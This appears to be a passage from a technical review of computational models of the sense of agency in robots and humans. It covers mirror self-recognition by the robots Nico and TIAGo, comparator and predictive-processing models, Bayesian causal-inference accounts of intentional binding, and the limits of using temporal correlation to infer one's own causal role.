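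In the "inanimate" model, the object appears to move only at random, for example because of camera noise. In the "self" model, its movement depends on whether Nico's motors are running. The "animate other" model is a copy of the "self" model in which the motors belong to someone else, so Nico cannot observe them and has to infer from the object's movement when they are probably running. Nico has no separate information about how people move, so it uses its own pattern of starting and stopping as an approximation.

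Nico learned the probabilities by watching its arm for four minutes. They all started at 50%, and Nico was not told which object was the arm. On average, the learned probability that an object would appear to move in an observation was 73% for the arm when the motors were running, 11% for the arm when they were not, and 2% for an inanimate object.

The table shows, for each model, the probability that an object moves in three observations in a row. The figures for "animate other" are approximate and based on the assumption that the hidden motors run for about one second in every five, as Nico's did.

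| Model | Nico's motors running | Nico's motors idle |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.73³ ≈ 0.39 | 0.11³ ≈ 0.001 |
| Animate other | about 0.15 | about 0.15 |
| Inanimate | 0.02³ = 0.000008 | 0.02³ = 0.000008 |

Nico multiplies these figures by its initial probabilities, which are 0.8 for "inanimate" and 0.1 for each of the others, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. If its motors were running, the probability of "self" is about 70%. If they were idle, the probability of "animate other" is about 99%. Nico updates these probabilities in the same way with each further observation. Observations in which nothing moves also count, since an object that stays still whenever the motors are idle fits the "self" model.

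Gold and Scassellati then fixed the learned probabilities and put Nico in front of a mirror. Nico classed its reflection as "self" after one complete movement of the arm. It then watched Gold for two minutes while he sat almost still, drank from a bottle and juggled, and it classed him as "animate other". They repeated the procedure 20 times, including the learning, and Nico classed both its reflection and Gold correctly every time.

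Juggling is a useful test because a juggler moves constantly, including whenever the robot moves. A robot that checked only whether motion accompanied its own actions would mistake the juggler for itself. Nico did not make this mistake, because Gold kept moving while Nico's motors were idle, and this counted heavily against "self". The necessity index in Stoytchev's method likewise counts movement without a motor command against "self". But Gold was not trying to move in time with Nico, so this was an easier test than the hand-shaking one. Stoytchev reports that in a later study by Gold and Scassellati, a person who tried to mimic the robot did not confuse it.

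Gold and Scassellati also concluded that matching movement with motor activity can be enough for at least part of the mirror test. In the original version, the psychologist Gordon Gallup put spots of red dye on a chimpanzee's eyebrow and ear while it was unconscious, and the animal later used a mirror to reach for them. Some researchers take success as a sign that an animal has some idea of how it appears to others. Nico recognised its reflection without any such idea, but it did not take the full test, which would have required it to know what it normally looked like and to reach for a spot on its own body. Its success also doesn't show that animals use the same method. Nico learned in four minutes, whereas children need nearly two years. In the Yale Alumni Magazine, Scassellati compares his work to that of an ornithologist building an aeroplane, who can learn what problems any flying thing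 faces but won't fully understand birds that way.

### An agency index from spiking neurons

The software in Nico and in Stoytchev's robot calculated probabilities explicitly. Pitti, Mori and colleagues (2009), in *Contingency Perception and Agency Measure in Visuo-Motor Spiking Neural Networks*, tried to get a similar result from spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that neuroscientists have observed in many parts of the brain. Under this rule, the connection from one neuron to another becomes stronger if the first regularly fires just before the second, and weaker if their firing is unrelated. In the simulation, the rule worked over about 20 milliseconds.

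Pitti and colleagues applied it to a simple robot head with two cameras and three motors that turned the neck and eyes. Some simulated neurons responded to parts of the camera image. Others responded to the positions of the motors and also moved the head. Each neuron began with 100 random connections of equal strength. The robot then looked around a laboratory with people in it. After about ten minutes, most connections had become either very strong or very weak. Each strong connection worked as a small prediction, because when its first neuron fired, the second was likely to fire a few milliseconds later.

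The agency index measures how well these predictions match the input that arrives. Precision is the share of the network's predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the actual input that the network predicted. Pitti and colleagues combine the two with the F-measure, a formula from research on search engines that is high only if both fractions are high. An index of 0 means that nothing matched, and 1 means a perfect match. If 15% of the predictions were right and they covered 15% of the input, the index would be 0.15.

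In normal operation, the index averaged a little above 0.15 and could change sharply within seconds. When Pitti and colleagues delayed the camera image by 300 milliseconds, the head moved more erratically and the index fell below 0.1. They also compared delays of up to 2.5 seconds. The index dropped steadily as the delay increased to about 500 milliseconds, then stayed near 0.05 at longer delays.

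The index therefore responds to timing as a measure of agency should, and Pitti and colleagues compare the result with studies of infants, in which the corresponding change comes at around 300 milliseconds. But a machine can recognise its own actions after a longer delay. Stoytchev's robot did so even though its arm took more than a second to respond, because it had learned to expect that delay. An unexpected extra 300 milliseconds would have shifted the average delay to about 1.34 seconds, just outside the window, and most of the robot's movements would no longer have counted as timely. In both systems, the result depends on whether the delay matches the one the system has learned.

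### The mirror and the visitor

When Pitti and colleagues placed a mirror in front of the head, the index rose to a peak well above its normal level. They had covered the robot with a conspicuous mask and found it hard to get good results without it. When a person faced the robot instead, the index was about as high as with the mirror. The index could therefore be used to tell a reflection or a person from an ordinary view of the room, but not to tell the reflection from the person.

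Pitti and colleagues see this as a strength, arguing that the index reflects a level of agency that the robot shares with its partner, which could be a first step towards relating oneself to others. Watson's work gives this some support. According to Beier and Carey (2013), he suggested that infants from about four months prefer things that respond to them often but not perfectly, and that this preference directs them towards other people. A person facing the robot might well respond this way. But in Watson's account, the difference between perfect and imperfect contingency separates self from other, and the index did not detect that difference.

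The index could also have risen simply because the image became easier to predict, whatever caused the movement, since it is a single score for everything in view. A nearby face, real or reflected, puts most of the noticeable motion in the centre of the image, where the simulated eye has the most neurons. The need for a mask suggests that visibility mattered a good deal. Stoytchev's robot and Nico kept a separate score for each marker or object, and lowered it when that marker or object moved while the robot was still. Pitti's index does not do this, so good timing across the whole scene can't show which movements are the robot's own.

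A control condition that Bahrick and Watson used with infants would help decide between these explanations. If the robot watched a recording of a person, it would see the same kind of face and movement, but nothing would respond to it. If the index were still as high as before, that would mean it had little to do with contingency.

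## Is a correct prediction of one's own effects enough?

Stoytchev's robot and Nico considered when something moved, but not where it went or how far. A person's hand raised at the right moment could pass for the robot's arm even if the arm was swinging sideways. A robot that can predict what a command will do can apply a stricter test by also checking whether the movement went where the robot expected.

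The neuroscientist Chris Frith and colleagues turned the comparator model from a theory of motor control into an account of the sense of agency, based on whether people correctly predict the effects of their actions. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* explains the classical version with the example of someone who wants to turn on a light. An inverse model, which works backwards from a desired result to a movement, produces a command to press the switch. A forward model uses a copy of that command, called the efference copy, to predict that the light will come on. When it does, the comparator finds a match.

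Predicting the effects of one's own movements is useful for motor control, apart from any role in agency. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a system relying on feedback alone would be slow to respond to errors. On the comparator model, the sense of agency uses mechanisms that already exist for controlling movement.

### From an error to a verdict

For a robot, the model comes down to two lines:

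predicted state = f(state, action)

error = actual state − predicted state

Suppose a robot's elbow is at 30 degrees and the robot commands a turn of 10. The forward model f then predicts 40. If the elbow ends up at 41 degrees, the prediction error is 1. If a technician bumps the arm and the elbow ends up at 47, the error is 7.

The robot still has to turn this number into "mine" or "not mine", most simply by using a threshold. With a limit of 5 degrees, the first movement counts as the robot's own and the second does not. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* similarly describes a comparator model of people in which a mismatch weakens the sense of agency and a large enough one removes it.

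A likelihood takes into account how large the robot's errors usually are. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, an error of 1 degree is about 400 times as likely as an error of 7 degrees. Likelihoods also let the robot combine observations, as Nico did. Three errors of 4 degrees would each fall within the threshold. But each is only about a seventh as likely as a perfect prediction, and the three together are about 1/400 as likely as three perfect predictions, so the robot would have good reason to suspect something was interfering with its arm.

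### Recognising a reflection

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, used likelihoods in this way on TIAGo, a humanoid robot with a seven-joint arm and a head-mounted camera. One neural network had learned what the camera records when the robot waves its hand in front of itself. It estimated the probability that the arm had produced a movement from the joint angles, the commanded speeds and the directions of movement in the image. A second network learned, in front of the mirror, where in the image the hand should appear for given joint angles.

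At each step the software calculated:

evidence for "self" = log-likelihood of the position error + log of the first network's probability

It kept a running total and converted this into a probability that the robot was looking at itself. A single surprising movement could reduce that probability sharply.

The robot TIAGo waved its hand left and right with random pauses. At first it could not predict where the hand would appear in the mirror, and it did not recognise itself. After about ten seconds of learning, its prediction errors fell and the probability it assigned to "self" rose. Lanillos and colleagues ran ten trials at each of ten positions in front of the mirror, and the robot classified its reflection correctly in all 100.

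The researchers then placed TIAGo opposite a similar robot that made the same movements with its own random pauses. The image no longer depended on TIAGo's commands, so the second network had nothing to learn. The errors stayed large, and TIAGo classified the other robot as "not self". It also classified a person who tried to copy it as "not self", because even small delays and differences were evidence against "self".

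Lanillos and colleagues accept that the robot TIAGo would mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself. They point out that people also perceive agency over an arm that moves in step with their commands at every instant. This similarity may make the robot a better model of people, but it would still have misidentified its partner.

The design also mixes agency with ownership. The second network predicts the image from the joint angles, not the command, so its prediction should still be right if a technician waved the arm in front of the mirror. Only the first network, which uses the commanded speeds, could detect that the robot had not made the movement.

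TIAGo could even produce a match with something it did not control. Its software reduced prediction errors by revising its estimate of the arm's position and by moving the arm. When another robot or a person was in front of it, this sometimes made its arm follow the other's hand, as if imitating it. Following the hand closely would reduce the error even though the other agent was leading.

Another robot used a larger network to predict the visual consequences of its commands. *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model* reports that the robot's prediction error was higher when a person was acting in view than when the robot saw only itself. The robot could also use its predictions to reduce the visual effect of its own movements, much as the efference copy was supposed to do for the fly. The higher error is a useful sign that someone else is moving, but an error measured over the whole scene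 has the same weakness as Pitti's agency index.

### Adding time and using the result

TIAGo checked timing only indirectly, because a late movement puts the hand in the wrong place. Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*, made timing a separate part of the comparison. Their model is a simulation that writes digits. It learned from one person's handwriting, and it predicts both the shape of the strokes and the time between them. It scores what it sees like this:

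match = similarity of shape × exp(−(actual delay − predicted delay)² ÷ (2 × tolerance²))

If a stroke comes exactly on time, the second factor is 1. If the timing is off by the tolerance, the factor is about 0.61, and if it is off by twice as much, about 0.14. A stroke with the right shape at the wrong time therefore gets a low score. The model then updates its estimate of agency:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (match − old estimate)

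K is a weight that depends on how well the model has been predicting. Each new match moves the estimate only part of the way, so one odd stroke does not change it completely.

In one test the model wrote a 9 and received images of its own writing, and the estimate rose quickly. In another it wrote a 1 but received images of someone writing a 3, and the estimate stayed at about 0.2. Kahl and Kopp suggest that it rose at all because a 3 and a 1 begin similarly. The simulation gives the same result every time, and they compared only these two cases, so the tests illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its reliability.

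The model did not produce the 3 in the images, so a low estimate such as 0.2 is correct if it refers to what the model saw. But the model did write a digit, so 0.2 is too low if it refers to whether the model acted. Kahl and Kopp describe the false images as a way to trick the model into doubting its own action. A separate signal also indicated which digit to write, so the model never had to work out whether it was acting at all.

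Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, used a similar estimate to guide behaviour. They call it a sense of control, meaning how far an action is going as intended. Their simulated agent steers a descending spaceship around obstacles while drift pushes it off course. A fast layer compares each movement with the intended one and updates a score. A slower layer has its own score, which it adjusts towards the fast layer's every 50 milliseconds, in steps of 0.1. When its score falls below a set limit, the slower layer selects a new strategy.

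Across 60 runs, both scores tended to rise after the agent changed strategy, so changing usually improved its assessment of its control. Raising the limit led to more changes and higher scores, but not to fewer crashes. The agent crashed least when it gave the two layers equal weight.

A ship can move exactly as intended and still hit something if the intended movement was a bad one. The score also does not indicate what moved the ship. If drift happened to carry it where the agent was trying to steer, there would be no error, and the agent's sense of control would rise.

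Butz and colleagues describe the current approach as a "double comparator", a term Lanillos and colleagues had used for TIAGo. The first comparator uses prediction errors to correct the robot's movements and its estimate of its own body. The second monitors how well the predictions, including their timing, fit over time and accumulates evidence about whether the robot is the source. Butz and colleagues suggest that it may also need to track how uncertain the competing explanations are.

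They write that this approach can "in principle" extend from movements to effects on the outside world, but that many questions about the mechanisms remain open. A robot would need to represent objects and events as well as motor signals. They consider it hardest to explain how a system selects the aspects of a situation that matter, and they leave this problem for future work. For a lamp, these aspects might include a timer and a second switch on the wall. The equation for f can be used only after somebody has decided what belongs in "state".

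### A sunrise and a slip

Even a robot with an excellent forward model might not know what it had caused. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019), in *A match does not make a sense*, question whether the comparator model is enough to explain the sense of agency. It may not be, because a robot can correctly predict an event that something else causes, or fail to predict one that it causes itself.

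Suppose a robot's "state" includes the time of day, and the robot has learned when the sun rises. One morning it presses a switch it knows is disconnected, just as the sunrise brightens the room. Later, it accidentally knocks a working switch while reaching for a cup. The table compares these cases with an ordinary press at night, using invented brightness values in lux.

| Event | Predicted with the action | Predicted without it | Actual | Error | Did the robot cause the light? |
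|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a working switch at night | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | Yes |
| Pressing a disconnected switch at sunrise | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | No |
| Knocking a switch while reaching for a cup | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | Yes |

The prediction matches the outcome as well at sunrise as it does for an ordinary press. The function f takes both the state and the action as inputs, but at sunrise its output depends only on the time of day, which is part of the state. The match is evidence that f is accurate, but not that the action made any difference.

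A defender of the comparator model can reply that this is the wrong kind of prediction. *The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) defends a version in which the prediction comes from a copy of the motor command. When an outside force causes a movement, there is either no such prediction or a different one. The robot predicted the sunrise from the time, so on this view the match should not count.

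An engineer could build this in by running f twice, once with the action and once without it. The two predictions differ by 200 lux for the working switch and by nothing at sunrise, which gives the right answer in both cases. But this changes the model substantially, because the result now depends on comparing two predictions, one of them about something that did not happen.

The repair also depends on what f has learned. Suppose the robot had no clock, and its program had always made it press the switch at dawn and at no other time. It would learn that the room brightens after a press and hardly ever brightens otherwise. Its prediction would come from the command and would be right every morning. If f were run without the press, it would predict continued darkness. The robot would conclude that it makes the sun rise, and more mornings of the same routine would strengthen this conclusion.

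According to Lanillos and colleagues, Zaadnoordijk and colleagues propose that a system should detect contingency and infer causes, as well as match predicted effects to observed ones. Lanillos and colleagues regard their own model as similar because it checks contingency as well as prediction error. However, a perfectly synchronised partner would pass both checks. The contingency check makes the test stricter but does not show what caused the movement.

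The slip causes the opposite mistake. The robot turned on the light, but the error is 200, so a comparator would return "not mine". Running f twice does not help, because the robot did not predict that its arm would touch the switch, so both predictions are wrong. The same thing can happen with the arm itself. If a gear slips and the elbow ends up at 47 degrees instead of 40, the error is 7 degrees, the same as when the technician bumped the arm, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

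People seem to tolerate such errors. Carruthers describes an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which participants moved a mouse with a hand they could not see and saw only a line on a screen. On some trials the line deviated from the direction of the mouse. Participants corrected for deviations of 5 or 10 degrees without being able to report them, and reported only deviations of 15 degrees or more. They did not feel that anyone else was controlling their hand.

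Critics of the comparator model use this result to argue that people do not need to be aware of their actual movements to have a sense of agency. Carruthers answers that the model requires the motor system to register the movement, not the person to be aware of it. The participants' corrections show that their motor systems did so. This answers the objection about awareness well, but it makes the participants' mistake harder to explain, because their motor systems detected the mismatch well enough to correct it and they still had a sense of agency. Carruthers accepts that the model needs changes here, perhaps by leaving some kinds of feedback out of the comparison under some conditions.

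Comparing the outcome with the goal instead of the prediction would not help, since a slip matches neither. Christensen and Grunbaum favour a simpler account for bodily movements, in which the motor signal explains the sense of agency without a comparison. This account credits the robot with the movement when its gear slips, because the robot sent a command. But it would also credit the robot with a technician's push if the push came during a commanded movement.

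Another reply, found in *The Forward Model*, treats the comparator as a mechanism for the feeling of agency but not, by itself, for the judgement of agency. A robot could judge correctly whether it had turned on the light by checking whether its arm had passed the switch when the light came on, but that information would not come from the comparator.

Engineers can also design a robot to treat a large prediction error as a sign of a change to its own body rather than of someone else's presence. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a version of the mirror test for Nao, a small humanoid robot. A network learned what the robot's face looked like, and when the face was marked, the network failed to predict the marked area. The robot then reached for that part of its face.

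In people, even the feeling of agency may depend on more than the comparison. Synofzik and colleagues cite a study by Wilke and colleagues in which the emotional value of an outcome changed how participants perceived the action that preceded it. They also argue that a comparison may sometimes be unnecessary. In Wegner's experiment with another person's hands, the participants probably had no efference copy from which to make a detailed prediction.

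In *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009), Carruthers argues that the comparator model is supported by the case of G.L., a patient who lost touch and the sense of limb position from the mouth down. G.L. has to watch her movements to control them. When she saw a video of herself gesturing in conversation, she said that she had not felt in control of those gestures at the time. The model predicts this when there is no feedback to compare, although Carruthers notes that researchers would need to study such cases more systematically. The case supports the claim that a comparison is necessary for a feeling of agency, but the dispute is over whether it is sufficient.

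Carruthers concedes that the comparator model needs a different adjustment for each problematic case, and that there is no principled way to predict which version will apply. He still prefers it to the account from Synofzik and colleagues, in which people weigh several kinds of evidence, because he isn't sure that any result could count against that account. This is a fair concern about a theory of human experience, but it matters less for a robot, whose builders can inspect the weight it gives each kind of evidence.

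## How can a machine weigh its own causal role against other explanations?

A prediction error measures how well one explanation fits. When a lamp comes on after a robot presses a switch, the robot also has to consider other explanations, such as a timer or a technician, and how likely each one was before the lamp came on. Bayes' rule, which Nico used to identify its own arm, combines these prior probabilities with the fit. Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019), in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, applied the rule to the question of whether an action caused a later event.

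One model of the sense of agency is based on an earlier model of ventriloquism. An audience hears the voice coming from the puppet's mouth because the sound and the moving lips fit together well enough to suggest a single source. The agency model replaces the lips and the voice with an action and an outcome, and uses the times of these two events instead of the locations of the lips and the voice.

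### Two noisy times

The model describes an observer who registers the times of the action and the outcome with random error. If the action caused the outcome, the observer expects a typical delay μ between them. If it did not, the two times are unrelated, and the outcome could come at any moment in a window of length T. The observer also has a prior probability that the action is the cause.

The interval between the two registered times varies because of errors in timing the action (σA), errors in timing the outcome (σO) and real variation in the causal delay (σAO). Together these give:

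σ² = σA² + σO² + σAO²

For an observed interval d, the probability that the action was the cause is then:

P(cause | d) = P(cause) × N(d) ÷ [P(cause) × N(d) + P(no cause) ÷ T]

N(d) = exp(−(d − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π))

N(d) is the height of a bell curve centred on the expected delay.

Suppose the lamp usually comes on 250 milliseconds after the robot presses the switch, with a standard deviation σ of 100 milliseconds. An unrelated light is equally likely to come on at any moment in a two-second window, so its probability density is 1/2000, or 0.0005, per millisecond. The robot initially gives each explanation a probability of 0.5, so the priors cancel out.

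| | Light after 250 ms | Light after 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Density if the press caused it | 0.0040 | 0.0002 |
| Density if it was unrelated | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Probability that the press caused it | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a second agent | 0.47 | 0.21 |

In the last row, a technician presses another switch at the same moment, and that switch takes equally long to work. This gives three explanations, each with a prior of one third. If the technician always pressed at the same moment as the robot, more presses would not show which of them was the cause. Coincidence would become very unlikely, but the probability that the robot was the cause would only approach 0.5.

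The robot could report either 0.89 or 0.47 for the same light, depending on which explanations its designer listed. If the designer left out the technician, the robot would report 0.89 even with the technician standing next to it. The formula divides all the probability among the listed explanations, so leaving one out makes the probabilities of the others too high.

Shortening the window T from two seconds to 250 milliseconds would reduce the well-timed light's probability to only 0.50, because an unrelated light would nearly always be well timed as well. Legaspi and Toyoizumi used this shorter window in their simulations. With their settings for a voluntary key press, a tone at exactly the expected moment leaves the probability of causation at its prior of 0.90. Timing in these simulations can lower the probability of causation but hardly raise it.

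### Confidence in the causal estimate

Legaspi and Toyoizumi do not use this probability as their measure of the sense of agency. Their observer estimates the action time, the outcome time and the presence of a causal link all at once. Their measure, "confidence in causal estimate" or CCE, is the height of the resulting probability distribution at its highest point, considering only the cases in which the action is the cause:

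CCE = σ ÷ (2π × σA × σO × σAO) × P(cause | d)

CCE is a density, so it can exceed 1. It is high when the interval fits the expected delay, the prior is high and the timing signals are precise. Legaspi and Toyoizumi propose that it corresponds to the feeling of agency. For the judgement of agency, their observer compares CCE with the highest density among the cases without a causal link, and accepts the explanation with the higher value.

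Comparing peaks can give a different answer from comparing probabilities. Suppose the lamp's real delay varies by only 10 milliseconds, and the rest of the robot's 100 milliseconds is measurement error. When the light comes on after 500 milliseconds, the probability of causation is still 0.26, but the causal peak is 3.5 times as high as the peak for the other explanation. A narrow range of expected delays makes the causal peak tall and thin, and comparing heights ignores width. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot probably caused the light should use the probability.

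### Fitting the binding experiments

Legaspi and Toyoizumi tested the model on the experiment by Haggard and colleagues in which a tone followed a key press, an induced twitch or a click. They took the delay and error of each signal from trials with a single event. They then chose the expected delay (230 milliseconds) and the priors (0.9 for the press and the twitch, 0.1 for the click) that best fitted the data.

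When the observer accepts a causal link, the perceived interval moves towards 230 milliseconds, and the less precise signal shifts further. The press and the tone registered 259 milliseconds apart on average, so the interval shrinks. The twitch registered late, only 182 milliseconds before the tone, so this interval stretches. The table compares the measured shifts with the averages the model's formulas give for these settings.

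| First event | First event, measured | First event, model | Tone, measured | Tone, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 ms | +13 ms | −46 ms | −15 ms |
| Induced twitch | −27 ms | −26 ms | +31 ms | +20 ms |
| Click without movement | −7 ms | about 0 | −8 ms | about 0 |

The model matches the shifts of the press and the twitch well, but after a press it moves the tone only a third as far as people do. It also underestimates the tone's shift in an experiment by Wolpe and colleagues, who played the tone against background noise. As the noise increased, the shift grew from 51 to 65 and then 105 milliseconds, whereas the formulas give about 24, 26 and 47.

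Legaspi and Toyoizumi claim only a qualitative fit, but the gap is relevant to their claim that one mechanism explains both shifts. Wolpe and colleagues suggested a separate mechanism for the tone, in which the brain prepares for the sound and so perceives it sooner. The directions of the shifts are also weak evidence for the model, because it can produce both shrinking and stretching only if the expected delay is between 182 and 259 milliseconds, and Legaspi and Toyoizumi searched within that range.

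Haggard and colleagues speculated that the interval between the twitch and the tone stretches because the mind separates events that its own agency can't plausibly link. The model's explanation is nearly the opposite, that the interval stretches because the observer does link the two. With the fitted values, the highest possible CCE for the twitch is only about 12% below that for the voluntary press.

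The model concerns whether the movement caused the tone, not who made the movement. If a technician pushed the robot's arm onto the switch, the robot could calculate the same probability as for its own press. It would need its log of motor commands to tell the two apart. Legaspi and Toyoizumi predict that even a person's unintended movement can produce a strong sense of agency if the signals are precise enough. They did not test CCE against people's reports of agency.

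### Rival models

In *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, Tanaka (2024) compared 12 models using the responses of 76 people in an online experiment. A tone followed each key press after 0, 250 or 500 milliseconds, in random order. Eight of the models were Bayesian, combining four ways of using the probabilities with two assumptions about the expected delay.

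| Model | How the person estimates the times | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | Picks "cause" or "no cause" at random, in proportion to their probabilities | 22 |
| Model averaging | Averages the estimates for "cause" and "no cause", weighted by probability | 19 |
| Legaspi and Toyoizumi's rule | Uses the higher peak | 11 |
| Model selection | Uses the more probable of "cause" and "no cause" | 4 |
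| False report | Sometimes reports the wrong event | 15 |
| Fixed criterion | Averages the two times if they are close enough | 5 |
| Mandatory integration | Always combines the two times | 0 |

Bayesian models fitted 56 of the 76 people best. This supports the general idea that people consider whether two events are causally linked before combining their times, but it gives less support to Legaspi and Toyoizumi's particular rule. After Tanaka excluded the 15 people in the false-report group, probability matching also gave the best fit for the remaining people as a group. However, Tanaka's tests on simulated data showed that some of the Bayesian models are hard to tell apart.

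The expected delay also differed. In the group analysis it was close to zero, as if people expected their actions to have immediate effects. The intervals shrank even when the press and the tone were simultaneous. People had placed single presses about 52 milliseconds too early and single tones 18 milliseconds too late, so with these errors alone a simultaneous pair would have seemed about 70 milliseconds apart. An expected delay of 230 milliseconds would have stretched this interval. Tanaka suggests that people may learn to expect about 230 milliseconds in experiments that always use a delay of 250 milliseconds.

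The false-report group suggests a problem with the measurements. Someone who occasionally reports the time of the tone when asked about the press will appear to show binding even if their perception of time has not changed. A model with an error rate of about 4% fitted the pooled data from all 76 people better than any Bayesian model.

A model can also predict binding accurately without explaining the sense of agency, because researchers still dispute whether binding measures it. In *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets*, Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues (2025) instead model the weaker response people have to sensations they produce themselves. In their model, the response weakens when the observer infers an internal cause. This extends the Bayesian approach to another kind of evidence, though the weaker response is also an indirect measure of agency.

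Direct ratings of agency fit less well with CCE. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (Constant, Salomon and Filevich, 2022), people moved a finger out of sight and watched a virtual hand make the same movement, either at once or up to 200 milliseconds later. The picture was bright or dim. Delays lowered agency ratings less when the picture was dim, as they should if people allowed for their own uncertainty. But a simpler model fitted better for 38 of the 40 people. In that model, people used the rating scale separately for bright and dim pictures and did not estimate their uncertainty.

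Legaspi and Toyoizumi intended CCE to describe the feeling of agency, so these results do not refute it. The results suggest that people's explicit judgements leave out the precision of the signals. A robot does not have to leave it out, since it can report both the probability that it caused an event and the precision of its measurements.

### Combining cues

A robot usually has more evidence than the timing. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, describe the sense of agency as the result of combining internal cues, such as motor signals, with external ones, such as what other people are doing. When several cues measure the same quantity, the best combination weights each one by its reliability:

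weight of a cue = (1 ÷ its variance) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ variance over all cues)

A cue with a standard deviation of 1 counts four times as much as one with a standard deviation of 2. To infer who caused something, Moore and Fletcher multiply the prior probability of each explanation by the probabilities of the cues under that explanation.

Suppose the robot has a touch sensor that registers a click in 90% of cases when its press turns on the lamp, and in 10% of cases when something else does. In the example with the technician, a click would raise the robot's probability that its press turned on the lamp from 0.47 to 0.89. A poorer sensor, with rates of 60% and 40%, would raise it only to 0.57. This calculation assumes that sensor errors and timing errors are independent. If one loose cable caused both, the robot would count the same evidence twice.

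Moore and Fletcher cite an experiment in which participants did not always know whether they or a confederate had produced an outcome. Binding was normal when they were unsure. It was stronger when they believed they had produced the outcome than when they believed the confederate had. Another experiment showed that hints about an outcome influence people more when they do not control the movement. Both results fit the idea that people rely more on outside cues when internal ones are weak or absent. Moore and Fletcher still call the evidence indirect and suggest varying the reliability of two cues independently.

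Such a test would also help with Carruthers's worry that no result could count against an account based on many kinds of evidence. If researchers measure the reliability of each cue separately, the theory predicts how much weight each cue should get, and the results could contradict that prediction. The theory is harder to refute when researchers also adjust the priors for each condition, as Legaspi and Toyoizumi did.

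Another cue is available even before the action. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews experiments in which people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. An earlier arrow, shown too briefly for them to notice, pointed in the same or the opposite direction. People felt more control over the colours when the two arrows matched, although their actual control was the same. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to the fluency of action selection, meaning how easily someone settles on an action.

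The easier choices were also faster, so people might have judged their control by their speed. Chambon and Haggard tested this by lengthening the time between the hidden arrow and the visible one, which slowed responses when the arrows agreed. People still felt more control in those trials.

Chambon and colleagues call this feeling an illusion, but suggest that fluency is useful in everyday life because people who readily know what to do can often predict what will happen. In *Synthetic agency*, Legaspi and colleagues propose measuring a machine's fluency by the entropy of its action probabilities, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. A choice between two actions with probabilities of 95% and 5% has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, while an even choice has 1 bit. But a robot can choose a switch without hesitation and then find that the switch is disconnected. If the robot already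 has a record of what the switch does, adding fluency to the calculation risks reproducing the human illusion.

### From the 2019 review to later systems

Legaspi and colleagues argued in 2019 that AI had only incomplete forms of a sense of agency. Most of the work was in robotics and relied on predicting sensations from movements, for example to cancel the noise of a robot's own motors. It left out background knowledge and cues from the surroundings. Researchers had studied how machines choose between actions and resolve conflicts between goals, but had not connected this to agency.

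In their review, Legaspi and colleagues emphasized causal reasoning, which a machine would need to explain why an action had not worked as expected. They drew on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divides such reasoning into correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if something had been different. They considered counterfactuals essential to a machine's sense of agency and thought that AI already had the necessary tools.

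Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model provides only part of this, because it infers a cause only after an outcome has occurred. The calculation leaves out a press that produces no light, although such a press is evidence about whether the switch works. A designer could let these failures lower the prior, but the model has no rule for doing so. Legaspi and Toyoizumi mention outcomes that occur only some of the time as a subject for future work.

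Later systems have filled some of the gaps. TIAGo accumulated evidence for and against "self" in front of a mirror, and the simulated spaceship pilot used its sense of control to change strategy, but both still relied mainly on prediction errors. Other research concerns human users. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (Dutta, 2025) reviews how Bayesian models could help designers of prosthetic limbs and brain–computer interfaces preserve the user's feeling of being in control.

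*From Prediction to Self* (2026) comes closer to testing a machine's causal role, using small neural systems. It compares two otherwise identical models, only one of which knows the system's action. The improvement in prediction from knowing the action is the "agency gain". A second test disconnects the action and calculates:

spike = prediction error with the action disconnected ÷ normal prediction error

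If the error doubles, the spike is 2. The system counts as having agency over what it observes only if the agency gain is positive and the spike is clearly above 1.

The robot that always pressed a switch at dawn would pass the first test if it had no clock, because information about the press would help it predict the light. It should fail the second test, because the room would brighten as predicted even with the switch disconnected. But the researchers carry out the second test from outside, so a system that passes may not have inferred that its own action matters.

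## Why is correlation in time not causation, and what does acting add?

*From Prediction to Self* disconnected a system's actions and checked whether its predictions got worse. A robot working alone has to get the same information by acting. How it chooses when to act matters, because with poor timing its commands may perfectly match, in its log, outcomes that the robot did not cause.

Suppose a robot presses a disconnected switch whenever it receives a signal from a timer that its software cannot inspect. The signals come at irregular moments, on average in one out of ten 200-millisecond intervals. The timer also flashes a lamp 200 milliseconds after each signal. A flash therefore follows every press after the same delay, and no flash comes without a press. Stoytchev's method would give the lamp a sufficiency index and a necessity index that are both 1.

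### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Statisticians often test for influence between two series of events by asking whether one helps to predict the other. Commands "Granger-cause" flashes, in a term that honours the economist Clive Granger, if past commands and past flashes together predict the next flash better than past flashes alone. Transfer entropy measures the improvement in bits:

transfer entropy = H(next flash | past flashes) − H(next flash | past flashes and past commands)

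H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. Since the timer is irregular, past flashes do not help to predict the next one. A flash has a probability of 0.1 in each interval, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Once the robot takes its latest command into account, no uncertainty remains, so the transfer entropy from commands to flashes is 0.47 bits, the highest possible value here. From flashes to commands, it is zero. Both measures suggest that the robot has a strong one-way influence on the lamp, although it has no effect on the lamp at all.

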